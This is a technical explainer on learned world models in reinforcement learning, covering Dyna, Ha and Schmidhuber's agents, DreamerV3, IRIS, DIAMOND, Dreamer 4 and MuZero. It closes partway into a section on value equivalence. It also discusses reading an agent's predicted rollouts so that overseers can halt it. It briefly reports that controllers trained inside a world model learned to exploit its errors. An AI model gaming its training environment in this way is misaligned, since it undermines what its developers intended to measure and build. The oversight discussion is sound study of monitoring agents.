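# Learned world models in reinforcement learning and their use for overseeing agents

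## What is a world model, and why would an agent learn one?

A world model is a learned predictor of what an agent's environment will do next, given what has happened so far and what the agent does now. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Many agents learn without a world model, but an agent that has one can try out actions on it instead of on the real environment. Engineers can also sometimes turn its predictions into pictures or text for a person to look at. Researchers have built world models for robots, cars and many video games. Atari Pong, one of the simplest of those games, is enough to explain most of the vocabulary.

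### The reinforcement learning loop

Pong is table tennis in two dimensions. In the version researchers use, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left (Farama Foundation, *Pong*). Each side tries to get the ball past the other's paddle. A match goes to 21 points, so the final margin is between −21 and 21.

The game sends the agent an observation, which is a colour image 210 pixels high and 160 wide, or 100,800 numbers. The agent then chooses an action. The standard interface offers six combinations of joystick and button, but they amount to the three choices that *An Approach to Partial Observability in Games* (2021) lists: move the paddle up, move it down, or do nothing. The game then advances a few frames and returns a new observation and a reward, which is +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 otherwise.

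The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy, usually a neural network that takes in observations and puts out a probability for each action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point won immediately. The return matters more than the next reward. In Pong, for example, the paddle movement that decides a point can come dozens of steps before the point, and the reward is zero at every step in between. Much of the difficulty of reinforcement learning is working out which earlier actions contributed to a reward.

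### Why one frame is not enough

A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) uses this example to explain the difference between an observation and a state. The state contains everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. In an Atari game, the console's 128 bytes of memory hold the whole state, but the screen shows only part of it. A task in which the agent's observations don't reveal the full state is called a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the present state, if the agent had it, would be enough to predict the next one.

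One common remedy is to give the agent its last four frames at once, so that it can use the differences between them to tell how the ball is moving. Hausknecht and Stone checked the 49 Atari games from an earlier, influential study and found none that remained partially observable with four frames. The other remedy is a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers from step to step and updates it with each new frame. Hausknecht and Stone tested this on Flickering Pong, a version of Pong in which the screen goes blank at random half of the time. A recurrent network that received one frame per step still played well, and individual units in its memory responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle or the agent missing it.

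Four frames are enough for most Atari games, but not for a driver who has to remember a cyclist who disappeared behind a lorry ten seconds ago. Agents outside such games therefore generally need some form of memory.

### Predicting the environment

Write hₜ for the history, meaning all observations and actions up to the present, and aₜ for the action the agent is about to take. A world model is a learned approximation of the conditional probability

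p(oₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

or, in words, how likely each possible next observation and reward is, given the history and this action. Some world models predict a summary of the next state instead of the observation, and some leave out the reward.

Suppose the ball was at column 100 one step ago and is at column 104 now. A good model of Pong assigns high probability to a next frame with the ball at column 108, and to a reward of zero. It predicts different positions for the right-hand paddle depending on whether the action is "up" or "down". This dependence on the action distinguishes a world model from an ordinary video predictor. The left-hand paddle moves too, so a good model must in effect model the opponent.

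The prediction is a distribution because environments can be random. Current versions of the Pong test environment are random on purpose. With probability one quarter, the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so even a perfect model must divide its probability between two paddle positions.

To predict several steps ahead, an agent can feed each predicted observation back into the model along with another action. The resulting sequence is called a rollout. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses "rollout" only for imagined sequences and calls a sequence from the real environment a "trajectory".

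Many successful agents don't learn a world model. The deep Q-network, the method that Hausknecht and Stone modified, takes in the last four frames and outputs one number per action, an estimate of the return that will follow. It then picks the action with the highest estimate. Someone who examined its output might learn that "up" has an estimated return of 0.8 and "down" −0.3, but not where the ball is about to go. This kind of learning is called model-free. Model-based reinforcement learning instead learns a predictor of the environment and uses it to improve the policy or compare actions. The distinction is less sharp than the names suggest, because a Q-value is also a prediction, one that compresses the entire future into a single number.

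### What the agent gains

The oldest argument for learning a model is that the agent then needs fewer real trials. *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) extended earlier work on Dyna, a family of programs that alternate between learning from the world and learning from a learned model of it. After each real step, the program updates its world model with what happened. It then takes several hypothetical steps in the model and applies the same learning rule to them as to real steps.

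Sutton's companion paper, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, measured the benefit of hypothetical steps in a maze on a 6-by-9 grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and none elsewhere. Without hypothetical steps, the program learns only the last move before the goal from its first successful trip, because no other move led to a reward, and each further trip adds about one move. With 100 hypothetical steps per real step, information about the reward spreads backwards through the model between real moves. Averaged over 100 runs, the program was then generally following the best path by its fourth trip.

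That is a large reduction in the experience needed, but not in computation. The maze was also a very favourable case, because the program always had its exact position and there were few enough positions to keep in a table. Sutton listed both as limits of the results.

A learned model reduces the number of real trials an agent needs, but the agent still needs a reason to check the model against its environment. In another of Sutton's experiments, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps in a maze that three Dyna programs had already learned. Only the program that received a bonus for trying actions it had not tried for a long time found the shortcut. The other two kept planning with a model that did not include it.

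Safety is a second reason. Oh points out that practice in the real world can be slow, expensive or dangerous for a robot or a self-driving car, and a crash inside a world model hurts nobody. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it is incomplete, because a model can predict crashes well only if someone supplies training data that contains crashes or something close to them.

An agent can also reuse a world model when its task changes. In Pong, the ball bounces the same way whatever the player wants. If the task changed from winning to keeping the rally going as long as possible, a deep Q-network's estimates would be mostly useless, since they are estimates of the old return. An agent with a world model could keep its model of the ball and the paddles and would need only a new reward. Oh describes this as decoupling the dynamics of the environment from the objectives of a particular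 task.

### From two networks to three parts

Dyna's maze program didn't need memory. Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, also from 1990, addressed the harder case in which the current input alone does not determine the best action. It used two recurrent networks. A model network learned to predict the next inputs, including "pain" and "pleasure" inputs that carried the reward, and a controller network chose the actions. Because the model was a neural network, the algorithm could use calculus to trace predicted pain back through it and work out how to change the controller's weights to reduce that pain.

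In one test task, the controller had to balance a pole on a cart without any information about speeds, which a single frame of Pong also lacks. Before learning, it kept the pole up for about 25 time steps. Within a few hundred trials, some attempts lasted more than 1,000 steps. But the best results came with what Schmidhuber called a perfect model, a set of equations written by hand. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a controller can learn through a model than that a network can learn the model itself.

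Schmidhuber also noted that when both networks learn together, the model concentrates on the situations the controller meets. He counted this as an advantage, and for a single task it is one. But it makes the model less suited to reuse. For example, a model trained alongside a Pong player that wins points quickly has had few long rallies to learn from.

Learned models that worked from raw pixels came much later. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, built an agent from three separately trained parts:

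- Vision (V) is an encoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, z, called a latent state.
- Memory (M) is a recurrent network that predicts a probability distribution over the next z from the current z, the action and its own memory, h.
- The controller (C) is the policy. It computes the action from z and h by a single linear formula.

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a car-racing game. They trained the vision model (V) and then the memory model (M) on these recordings without any reward, then searched for a good controller in the game itself. Almost all of the agent's parameters were in V and M, and the controller had just 867.

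The most important comparison is between controllers with and without the memory, h. With z alone, the car wobbled, missed sharp corners and averaged 632 points. A somewhat larger controller, still using only z, averaged 788. With both z and h, the average was 906, above the 900 needed to solve the task and the best earlier score of 838. Like a single frame of Pong, z doesn't show how things are moving, and h supplies that information.

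In a second experiment, the task was to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game Doom. Here M also learned to predict whether the player would die at the next step, which made it a complete substitute for the game. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside M and then moved it to the real game, where it survived an average of 1,092 time steps, above the required 750. They reached this score only after adding randomness to M's predictions, because earlier controllers had learned to exploit M's errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the split into vision, memory and controller as the pattern that later deep model-based methods inherited and modified.

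### Other things called world models

The term "world model" is now widely used outside reinforcement learning. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reports the AI researcher Yann LeCun's complaint that it "is quickly becoming a buzzword". He uses the term for something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its actions, which is close to the definition above.

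World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from the start-up founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, sorts current systems by what they put out: renderers produce images for human eyes, simulators produce states that programs can compute with, and planners produce actions. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, objects that one internal model could produce all of these, so the scheme classifies outputs and says nothing about the model behind them. The objection is fair, and World Labs itself grants that the categories are not fundamentally separate. For working out what a given author means, though, the output is a good place to start. Oh adds a use that the scheme leaves out, the "implicit" world model, where a network's internal representations capture regularities of the world without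 offering a separate predictor that anyone could run. Applied to Pong, the senses come apart like this:

| Sense | What it would provide for Pong |
|---|---|
| Video renderer | Frames of a match that look right to a viewer |
| Simulator | Positions and speeds of the ball and paddles, in a form another program can use |
| Planner's model | Predictions of what follows "up", "down" or no movement, for an agent to choose by |
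| Structure inside a language model | Internal activity that reveals the ball's position while the network processes a written account of a match |

A planner in World Labs' sense outputs actions, so in reinforcement learning terms it is a policy, possibly with a world model inside it. From here on, "world model" means the planner's model, a learned predictor that helps an agent choose actions. A learned simulator or renderer qualifies if it takes the agent's actions as input and the agent trains or plans with it. A language model qualifies when it predicts, in text, how an environment will respond to an action. Structure that researchers find inside a language model may help explain such predictions, but the structure alone doesn't give an agent a predictor it can query.

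### Reading the predictions before the agent acts

Oversight is the ability of a person, or of an automatic checking program, to understand, correct or stop what an agent does. With a model-free Pong player, an overseer has only a few numbers and the resulting move to examine. A world model is inspectable if someone can put its states and predictions into a form that a person or a checking program can examine. A decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into an image, is one tool for doing this. According to Oh, decoders can be used for both learning and interpretation.

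The hope is that an overseer could look at what an agent's world model predicts before the agent acts, and step in if the predicted outcome is bad. In Pong, the decoded rollout might show the ball going past the paddle. For a delivery robot, it might show a collision with a pedestrian two seconds ahead, early enough for a person or a program that checks every rollout to halt the robot. Having a world model somewhere in the agent is not enough for this. Ha and Schmidhuber's racing car had one, but its controller steered using the internal numbers of the memory model, M, without ever rolling out the road ahead. An engineer could have run M forward and decoded the result into a video of the next corner, but the controller would have chosen its steering without that video.

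## How are the encoder, the decoder and the latent dynamics built and trained?

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the three parts of their agent separately, whereas the later DreamerV3 trains all its parts at the same time. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, ran DreamerV3 with a single configuration on more than 150 tasks. On one of them, Pong, it scored 20 out of a possible 21 after 200 million frames. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model, a design that researchers still build on. For example, *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) tested a new method on four world models chosen to span the current designs, including DreamerV3.

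### The six parts of DreamerV3

At each step, the model receives a frame, xₜ, and represents the situation as a latent state made up of two lists, hₜ and zₜ. The list hₜ is a fixed-length summary of the history, and zₜ consists of categorical variables that add what the current frame shows. In the default model, hₜ contains 8,192 numbers and each variable in zₜ has 64 possible values.

Six networks do the work. In their equations, "~" means "drawn at random from".

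- The sequence model, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), takes in the previous latent state and the previous action and puts out the new hₜ. It is a recurrent network with no randomness of its own.
- The encoder, zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ), takes in hₜ and the new frame. It puts out a probability for each value of each variable in zₜ, and the program then draws the values.
- The dynamics predictor, ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ), has to produce the same probabilities from hₜ alone, without the frame.
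- The decoder, x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ), takes in the latent state and puts out a frame.
- The reward predictor, r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ), takes in the latent state and puts out a reward.
- The continue predictor, ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ | hₜ, zₜ), takes in the latent state and puts out the probability that the episode goes on.

The sequence model and the dynamics predictor together form the latent dynamics model, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Oh uses the first four parts in this list as a general template for world models.

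Suppose the previous frame of Pong had the ball at column 104, moving right by four columns per step, and the agent chose "up". The sequence model computes hₜ from the previous latent state and "up". The dynamics predictor uses only hₜ, and it gives high probability to values of zₜ that fit a ball at column 108 and a raised paddle. The real frame does show the ball at column 108, but the game has repeated the agent's earlier action, "down", so the paddle is lower than predicted. The encoder computes a zₜ that fits the lower paddle from hₜ and the real frame. The decoder then reconstructs the frame from hₜ and zₜ. The reward predictor outputs a value near 0 because nobody has won the point, and the continue predictor outputs a probability near 1 because neither player has reached 21.

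Training does not assign separate variables to the ball and the paddle, so the values in zₜ are arbitrary codes that a person would need the decoder to interpret.

A rollout has no new frames to encode, so the program doesn't use the encoder. Instead, it draws ẑₜ from the dynamics predictor, uses it in place of zₜ, feeds it into the sequence model with the next action, and repeats. Given five frames of a maze or a walking robot and the actions that followed, Hafner and colleagues' model produced 45 further frames this way. DreamerV3's policy learns directly from hₜ and zₜ, so the program runs the decoder during a rollout only if someone wants to see it as pictures.

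### The loss

Training adjusts all six networks to reduce a single number, the loss. For each step of a recorded sequence, it is a weighted sum of a prediction term, a dynamics term and a representation term:

L = 1 × L_pred + 1 × L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

The prediction term penalises the decoder, the reward predictor and the continue predictor for giving low probability to what really happened:

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | zₜ, hₜ) − ln p(rₜ | zₜ, hₜ) − ln p(cₜ | zₜ, hₜ)

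For an image, the first part amounts to the squared difference between the real pixels and those the decoder produces. The reward predictor instead assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible values, which are close together near zero and farther apart as they get larger in either direction. The same settings therefore work for both Pong, where a reward is at most 1, and games where a single reward can be hundreds of points.

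This term also trains the encoder, because the decoder can only reconstruct what zₜ and hₜ contain. Sampling a value at random gives the training algorithm no gradient to follow, so DreamerV3 uses a standard method, the straight-through gradient, which treats the sampling step as if it had passed the probabilities on unchanged. In a test on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value prediction signal from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal. The decoder that lets a person look at DreamerV3's predictions is therefore also the main source of the agent's representations, although some newer models work without a decoder.

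The other two terms compare the encoder's probabilities, q, with the dynamics predictor's, p. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

It is zero when the two agree. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The two terms are

L_dyn = max(1, KL(sg(q) ‖ p))

L_rep = max(1, KL(q ‖ sg(p)))

where sg, the stop-gradient, tells the training algorithm to treat whatever is inside it as a constant. The two terms therefore always have the same value but train different networks. The dynamics term holds the encoder fixed and moves the prediction towards it. The representation term holds the prediction fixed and moves the encoder towards it, with a tenth of the weight.

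Take a single latent variable with two values, standing for "paddle high" and "paddle low", and suppose the encoder gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the dynamics predictor said 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

This is below 1, so both terms equal 1 whatever small change the networks make, and neither produces any training signal. If the predictor said 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is

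0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.98 − 0.22 = 1.76 nats

Both terms are now active and add 1.76 + 0.176 ≈ 1.93 to the loss. Their main effect is to move the predictor's 0.1 up towards 0.9. The full model sums the divergences of all the variables in zₜ before applying the floor of 1 nat.

Without the stop-gradient, the two terms would merge into one, with the same weight for both networks. That would be a problem because the encoder and the predictor can be made to agree either by improving the predictions or by making the encoder's output less informative. If the encoder produced the same zₜ for every frame, its output would be perfectly predictable and the divergence would be zero, but the decoder would no longer receive the position of the ball. The prediction term would hardly rise, since the ball covers only a few pixels. Hafner and colleagues call this a degenerate solution and use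 the floor to avoid it. Once the divergence is under 1 nat, discarding more information no longer lowers the loss.

Some divergence would also remain even with a perfect predictor. In Pong, for example, the previous action is sometimes repeated at random, and the predictor can give a repeat a probability of only one quarter. When the repeat happens and the encoder is certain of what the frame shows, the divergence is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. The encoder could remove this divergence by ignoring where the paddle is, which is a good reason to give the representation term a small weight.

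Earlier versions of Dreamer needed a different weight for each kind of task. Complex 3D scenes contain a lot of irrelevant detail, so they needed a high weight to simplify the representation, while games in which single pixels matter needed a low one. The floor combined with the weight of 0.1 worked for both. When Hafner and colleagues removed their stabilising techniques one at a time, they found that the design of these divergence terms mattered most. To prevent sudden spikes in the divergence, the encoder and the predictor also each mix 1% of a uniform distribution into their output, so no probability can reach zero. For a variable with two values, this caps the divergence at about 5.2 nats.

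### Frames as tokens

DreamerV3's dynamics predictor draws all the variables in zₜ independently, which is fast. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduces IRIS, an agent that instead predicts the parts of a frame in sequence. Its encoder turns a frame of 64 by 64 pixels into 16 tokens, each chosen from a learned vocabulary of 512. The tokens take up 144 bits, compared with 98,304 for the raw pixels. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, then predicts the next frame's 16 tokens, along with the reward and whether the episode ends. Each token can depend on the ones already chosen, so if the left-hand paddle might have moved up or down, one token can determine the direction and later tokens can match it.

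For Pong, 16 tokens per frame are enough. After 120 games of training, Micheli and colleagues gave the model two frames from a test match and the actions that followed. It reproduced the path of the ball, both paddles and the change on the scoreboard, pixel for pixel. However, this is a single sequence that they chose to show, and Pong has very little on the screen. In Alien, a maze game with many small figures, the same encoder often left out the player or put rewards in the wrong place. With 64 tokens per frame, it reproduced them correctly, and the agent's score rose by 36% in Alien, 121% in Asterix and 432% in Bank Heist.

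More tokens require more computation, because the computation in a transformer's attention mechanism grows with the square of the sequence length. According to *DreamFormer* (2026), some current designs use a grid of 16 or more tokens per frame, while others use eight or even one. The alternative to using fewer tokens is to predict them all at once, as *DashVMC* (2026) does for Geometry Dash, a game of jumping over obstacles in real time. Its transformer takes the last four frames and actions and outputs all 64 tokens of the next frame in one pass, along with an alive-or-dead score that serves the same purpose as DreamerV3's continue predictor.

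### Frames from noise

*Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) attributes some of IRIS's mistakes to compression. In frames that IRIS imagined for Asterix, an enemy became a reward, then an enemy, then a reward again. The two differ by only a few pixels, but an agent should approach rewards and avoid enemies. The paper's agent, DIAMOND, has no encoder or decoder for frames and predicts pixels directly by diffusion. In training, the program adds random noise to the real next frame, and a network learns to recover the clean frame from the noisy one, the preceding frames and the actions. To generate a new frame, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in three passes. A separate network predicts the reward and the end of the episode.

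On 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play in each, DIAMOND's average score was 1.46 on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1. IRIS scored 1.05. In Pong, DIAMOND averaged 20.4 points, DreamerV3 18.0 and IRIS 14.6, the same as the human reference score. Because IRIS and DIAMOND train their policies in similar ways, Alonso and colleagues attribute the difference between the two to the world model. DIAMOND, which works in pixels, did much worse than DreamerV3 in Bank Heist, scoring 20 to DreamerV3's 649.

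The number of passes affects whether a predicted frame shows an average of the possible futures or just one of them. In a single pass, a network trained on squared error minimizes its error by outputting the average of all possible next frames. In the game Boxing, where the opponent moves unpredictably, one pass gave a blurred opponent, while several passes gave a sharp one in a single position. In Pong, a single pass could show a faint left-hand paddle in two places, and several passes would show one solid paddle in one of them. The sharp frame looks more convincing, but it is only one sample and doesn't show how likely that future is. An overseer would have to generate several samples to estimate that.

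Diffusion is also slow, because each frame needs several denoising steps and the policy cannot choose the next action until the frame is finished. *Horizon Imagination* (Cohen, Nabati and colleagues, 2026) denoises several future frames at once. The policy picks provisional actions from the partly denoised frames and revises them as the frames become clearer. If it drew a fresh random action at every denoising step, the predicted future could keep changing, so the method fixes the random draw for each time step in advance. A provisional action then changes only if the policy's probabilities change. On a set of Atari and 3D tasks, the method maintained the agent's performance with half the usual number of denoising steps.

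### Dreamer 4: compress first, then denoise

Dreamer 4 combines compression with diffusion. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it mainly on Minecraft, a 3D video game in which players dig, build and craft tools. They used 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including mouse and keyboard actions. The model has two billion parameters, about a fifth of them in the part that compresses frames.

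The tokenizer contains both the encoder and the decoder. The encoder cuts each frame into patches and summarises them, together with earlier frames, in a small set of continuous numbers. The decoder turns these numbers back into patches. The tokenizer is trained by masked autoencoding. For each image, the program picks a masking rate between 0 and 90%, hides that share of the patches at random and trains the tokenizer to reconstruct the whole image. If a hidden patch contained the ball in Pong, the encoder would have to infer the ball's position from earlier frames. Hafner and colleagues found that masking made the videos they later generated more spatially consistent.

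Unlike DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 then freezes the tokenizer. A frozen encoder can't discard information to make its outputs more predictable, so Dreamer 4 needs neither a representation term nor a floor. However, the encoder also no longer adapts to what is hard for the dynamics model to predict.

The dynamics model is a transformer that takes in the sequence of past representations and actions. In training, the program mixes a clean representation, z₁, with random noise, z₀:

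z̃ = (1 − τ)z₀ + τz₁

The signal level, τ, runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for clean data. From z̃, τ, the actions and the history, the network puts out an estimate of the clean representation, ẑ₁. The direction in which to move follows from it:

v = (ẑ₁ − z̃) / (1 − τ)

This v is called the velocity. Suppose the clean value of one number is 1.0, the noise is −0.6 and τ is 0.5, so the mixture is 0.2. If the network correctly outputs 1.0, the velocity is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A step of 0.25 in τ then moves the number from 0.2 to 0.6, which is the mixture at τ = 0.75. A second step of the same size moves it to the clean value, 1.0.

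In practice the estimate changes from step to step, so large steps cause errors. Standard diffusion models take 64 steps or more. Dreamer 4 takes four per frame because it also receives the step size as an input. In training, the network makes two half-steps and learns to reach the same point in one. Hafner and colleagues measured the effect with the Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos; lower scores are better. Their starting model scored 306 with 64 steps and 875 with four. Step-size training reduced the four-step score to 329. *SplatWAM* (2026) has since applied the same training objective to 3D descriptions of a scene instead of compressed images.

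The finished model generates 21 frames per second on one graphics processor, slightly faster than Minecraft runs. It has no equivalent of hₜ and takes in only the last 9.6 seconds, so the frames showing a cyclist who disappeared behind a lorry ten seconds ago would be outside its input. A later training stage introduces rewards, adding tokens that carry the task and feed a reward predictor and a policy. Information passes from the rest of the transformer to these tokens but not back, so the task can influence predicted frames only through the actions.

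Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, classify world models separately by how they represent an observation and by how they predict the next one. The four designs differ in both respects, and in what they pass to the policy:

| Model | What a frame becomes | Passes per predicted frame | What the policy receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Multiple-choice variables, plus a running summary | 1 | The latent state |
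| IRIS | 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512 | 16 | The decoded image |
| DIAMOND | It stays an image | 3 | The generated image |
| Dreamer 4 | 256 tokens of continuous numbers | 4 | Internal values of the transformer |

The last column matters for inspecting an agent. IRIS's policy receives decoded images even in the real game, where each frame first passes through the encoder and decoder, so a person can look at exactly what the policy takes in. In DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4, the policy takes in numbers, and the pictures a person sees are decoded from them.

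### Why predict clean representations?

Many diffusion models predict the velocity, which is the clean data minus the noise, so they must reproduce fine-grained randomness in their output. Hafner and colleagues argue that this works when a model generates a whole video in one block, but that small errors build up when each frame becomes an input to the next. Their complete model reached a video distance of 57 with clean representations and 124 with velocities.

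Changing only what the network outputs barely reduced the distance, from 329 to 326. Also measuring the training error on clean representations reduced it to 151. The squared error in velocity is the squared error in the clean representation divided by (1 − τ)², so at τ = 0.9 the latter is multiplied by a hundred. Training on velocity errors therefore gives the most weight to inputs that are already almost clean, and much of the benefit seems to come from removing this imbalance. Giving less weight to very noisy inputs then reduced the distance to 102. Each change was added to the previous ones, so the measured benefit of each might have been different in another order.

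*Back to Basics* (2025) gives an independent argument for predicting clean data, which is that real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. A frame of Pong depends on little more than the ball, two paddles and the score, whereas noise for the same frame consists of 100,800 separate random numbers. A network with limited capacity can describe the frame but not the noise. *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models* (2026) proves this for a simplified, linear case. If the data pass through a layer wide enough for the data but narrower than the noise, predicting noise or velocity leaves an error that training cannot remove, while predicting clean data avoids it.

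*Rethinking the design space of Vanilla Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) instead recommends predicting something closer to velocity wherever the network has the capacity, because near the clean end a small error in the predicted data becomes a large error in the velocity. *Training Flow Matching* (2026) finds that factors other than the shape of the data affect which target is better. The concern about large velocity errors hardly applies to Dreamer 4. Its last step starts at τ = 0.75 and has length 0.25, so the division by 1 − τ and the multiplication by the step length cancel out, and the result is the network's own clean prediction. The argument about the shape of the data is also weaker for Dreamer 4 than for a model of pixels, because the tokenizer has already removed much of the redundancy.

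DIAMOND supports the narrower claim that clean targets matter when noise is heavy. Alonso and colleagues compared it with a version that always predicted the noise. When the input is nearly all noise, such a network can copy its input, so it learns little about the next frame. In Breakout, the noise-predicting version soon drifted into meaningless images. DIAMOND is trained to predict the clean frame when noise is heavy and the noise when it is light, and it remained stable for 1,000 steps, even with a single denoising pass per frame.

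### How many action labels does a model need?

A world model has to learn what actions do, but most video comes without a record of the actions taken. Hafner and colleagues tested how much this matters by training versions of Dreamer 4 on all 2,541 hours of Minecraft video, with the actions included for only some of those hours and a learned placeholder used for the rest. They then had each model predict 16 frames of unseen play from the real actions and compared the predictions with the real video. They measured similarity with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares individual pixels, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns.

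| Hours with actions | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |
| 2,541 | 100% | 100% |

The percentages show how much of the gap between no actions and all actions each model closed, not its absolute accuracy, and 16 frames are less than a second of play. Even so, labels for 4% of the video provided most of the benefit. In a second experiment, the model received actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, and video without actions for two regions that look very different. In those regions it still closed 76% of the gap in PSNR and 80% in SSIM.

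For Pong, this would mean that a model could learn how the ball and paddles move from recordings of other people's matches, and would need a few labelled games to learn which button moves the paddle up. But all of Hafner and colleagues' video came from one game with one set of controls. *DreamDojo* (2026) studied a harder transfer, from videos of people to a robot, and found that pretraining on video without actions helped only marginally.

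DreamDojo came much closer to matching a model trained on true action labels when it inferred substitute actions, called latent actions, from the video. A latent action is a code that one network extracts from the change between frames and another network uses to predict the later frame. But the code can pick up any change between frames. In Pong, it might record what the opponent's paddle did as well as the player's. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Olaf-World*, report that such codes often fail to carry over to new scenes because they mix actions with details of the scene. To counter this, they tie each code to the change it produces in the features of a separate, pretrained video network. Their model can then adapt to a new set of controls with about a minute of labelled video. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) trained a model on varied everyday video, then added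 a small network that translates known actions into latent ones. On planning tasks, the resulting model performed about as well as models trained with action labels from the start.

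## Can a world model work without a decoder?

Several strong agents have world models without a decoder. These models predict the next latent state but never turn it into an image. DreamerV3, by contrast, learns mostly from its decoder's reconstruction signal.

One reason to drop reconstruction is that much of an image is irrelevant to what the agent should do. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) gives the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field, which a model that predicts pixels has to try to predict. Another reason is that relevant details can be tiny, like the ball in Pong, which at eight pixels would be about 0.02% of the frame. A decoder can leave the ball out with almost no increase in reconstruction error. A loss based on future reward penalizes that omission much more, because without the ball the model can't distinguish a point about to be won from one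 about to be lost.

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) acknowledges that pixels are a rich source of information. In Pong, every frame gives a model something to learn from, but few steps bring a reward. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) concludes that reconstructing pixels can help when an agent needs geometry, but is harmful when a model uses its limited capacity on details irrelevant to action. A model trained without reconstruction needs some other training target.

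### MuZero: rewards, values and actions

MuZero, an agent from DeepMind, predicts only what it needs for planning. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions. With s for the latent state, they are:

- The representation function, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), is the encoder, and takes in the observations so far.
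- The dynamics function, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), takes in a latent state and a candidate action and puts out a reward and the next latent state.
- The prediction function, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), puts out a probability for each action and a value, which is an estimate of the return from that point on.

For training, the program takes a recorded stretch of play and encodes only the observations up to its start. It then runs the dynamics function for K = 5 steps, using the actions the agent really took, and adds up the errors in the three outputs:

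lₜ = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The last term only discourages large weights. The reward target, u, is the reward the agent received. The policy target, π, comes from a tree search, a procedure that tries out many action sequences in the model, and gives the share of the search that went to each action. In Atari games, the value target is

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

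or the next n real rewards plus the search's own estimate, ν, of everything after them.

Each action in these Atari games lasts four frames, so five steps cover 20 frames, about a third of a second. In Pong the score rarely changes in that time, so most of the information has to come from the value target. Suppose the ball is flying towards the top right corner and the agent chooses "up" five times. All five rewards are zero, but the value target depends on whether the agent went on to win the point. For the model to match that target, its latent state must reflect whether the paddle will reach the ball, but it needn't reflect the paddle's colour. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that training doesn't require the latent state to match the true state of the game or to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen.

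An agent can play extremely well with a world model that never predicts an observation. MuZero has such a model, and after 20 billion frames of training, its median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041% on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. It also matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that had been given the rules, at chess, shogi and Go.

### When two different futures count as the same

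Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal account of what such a model has to get right. It starts from the Bellman operator, which looks one step ahead. Take a model with rewards r and transition probabilities p, a policy π, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γv(S′) ]

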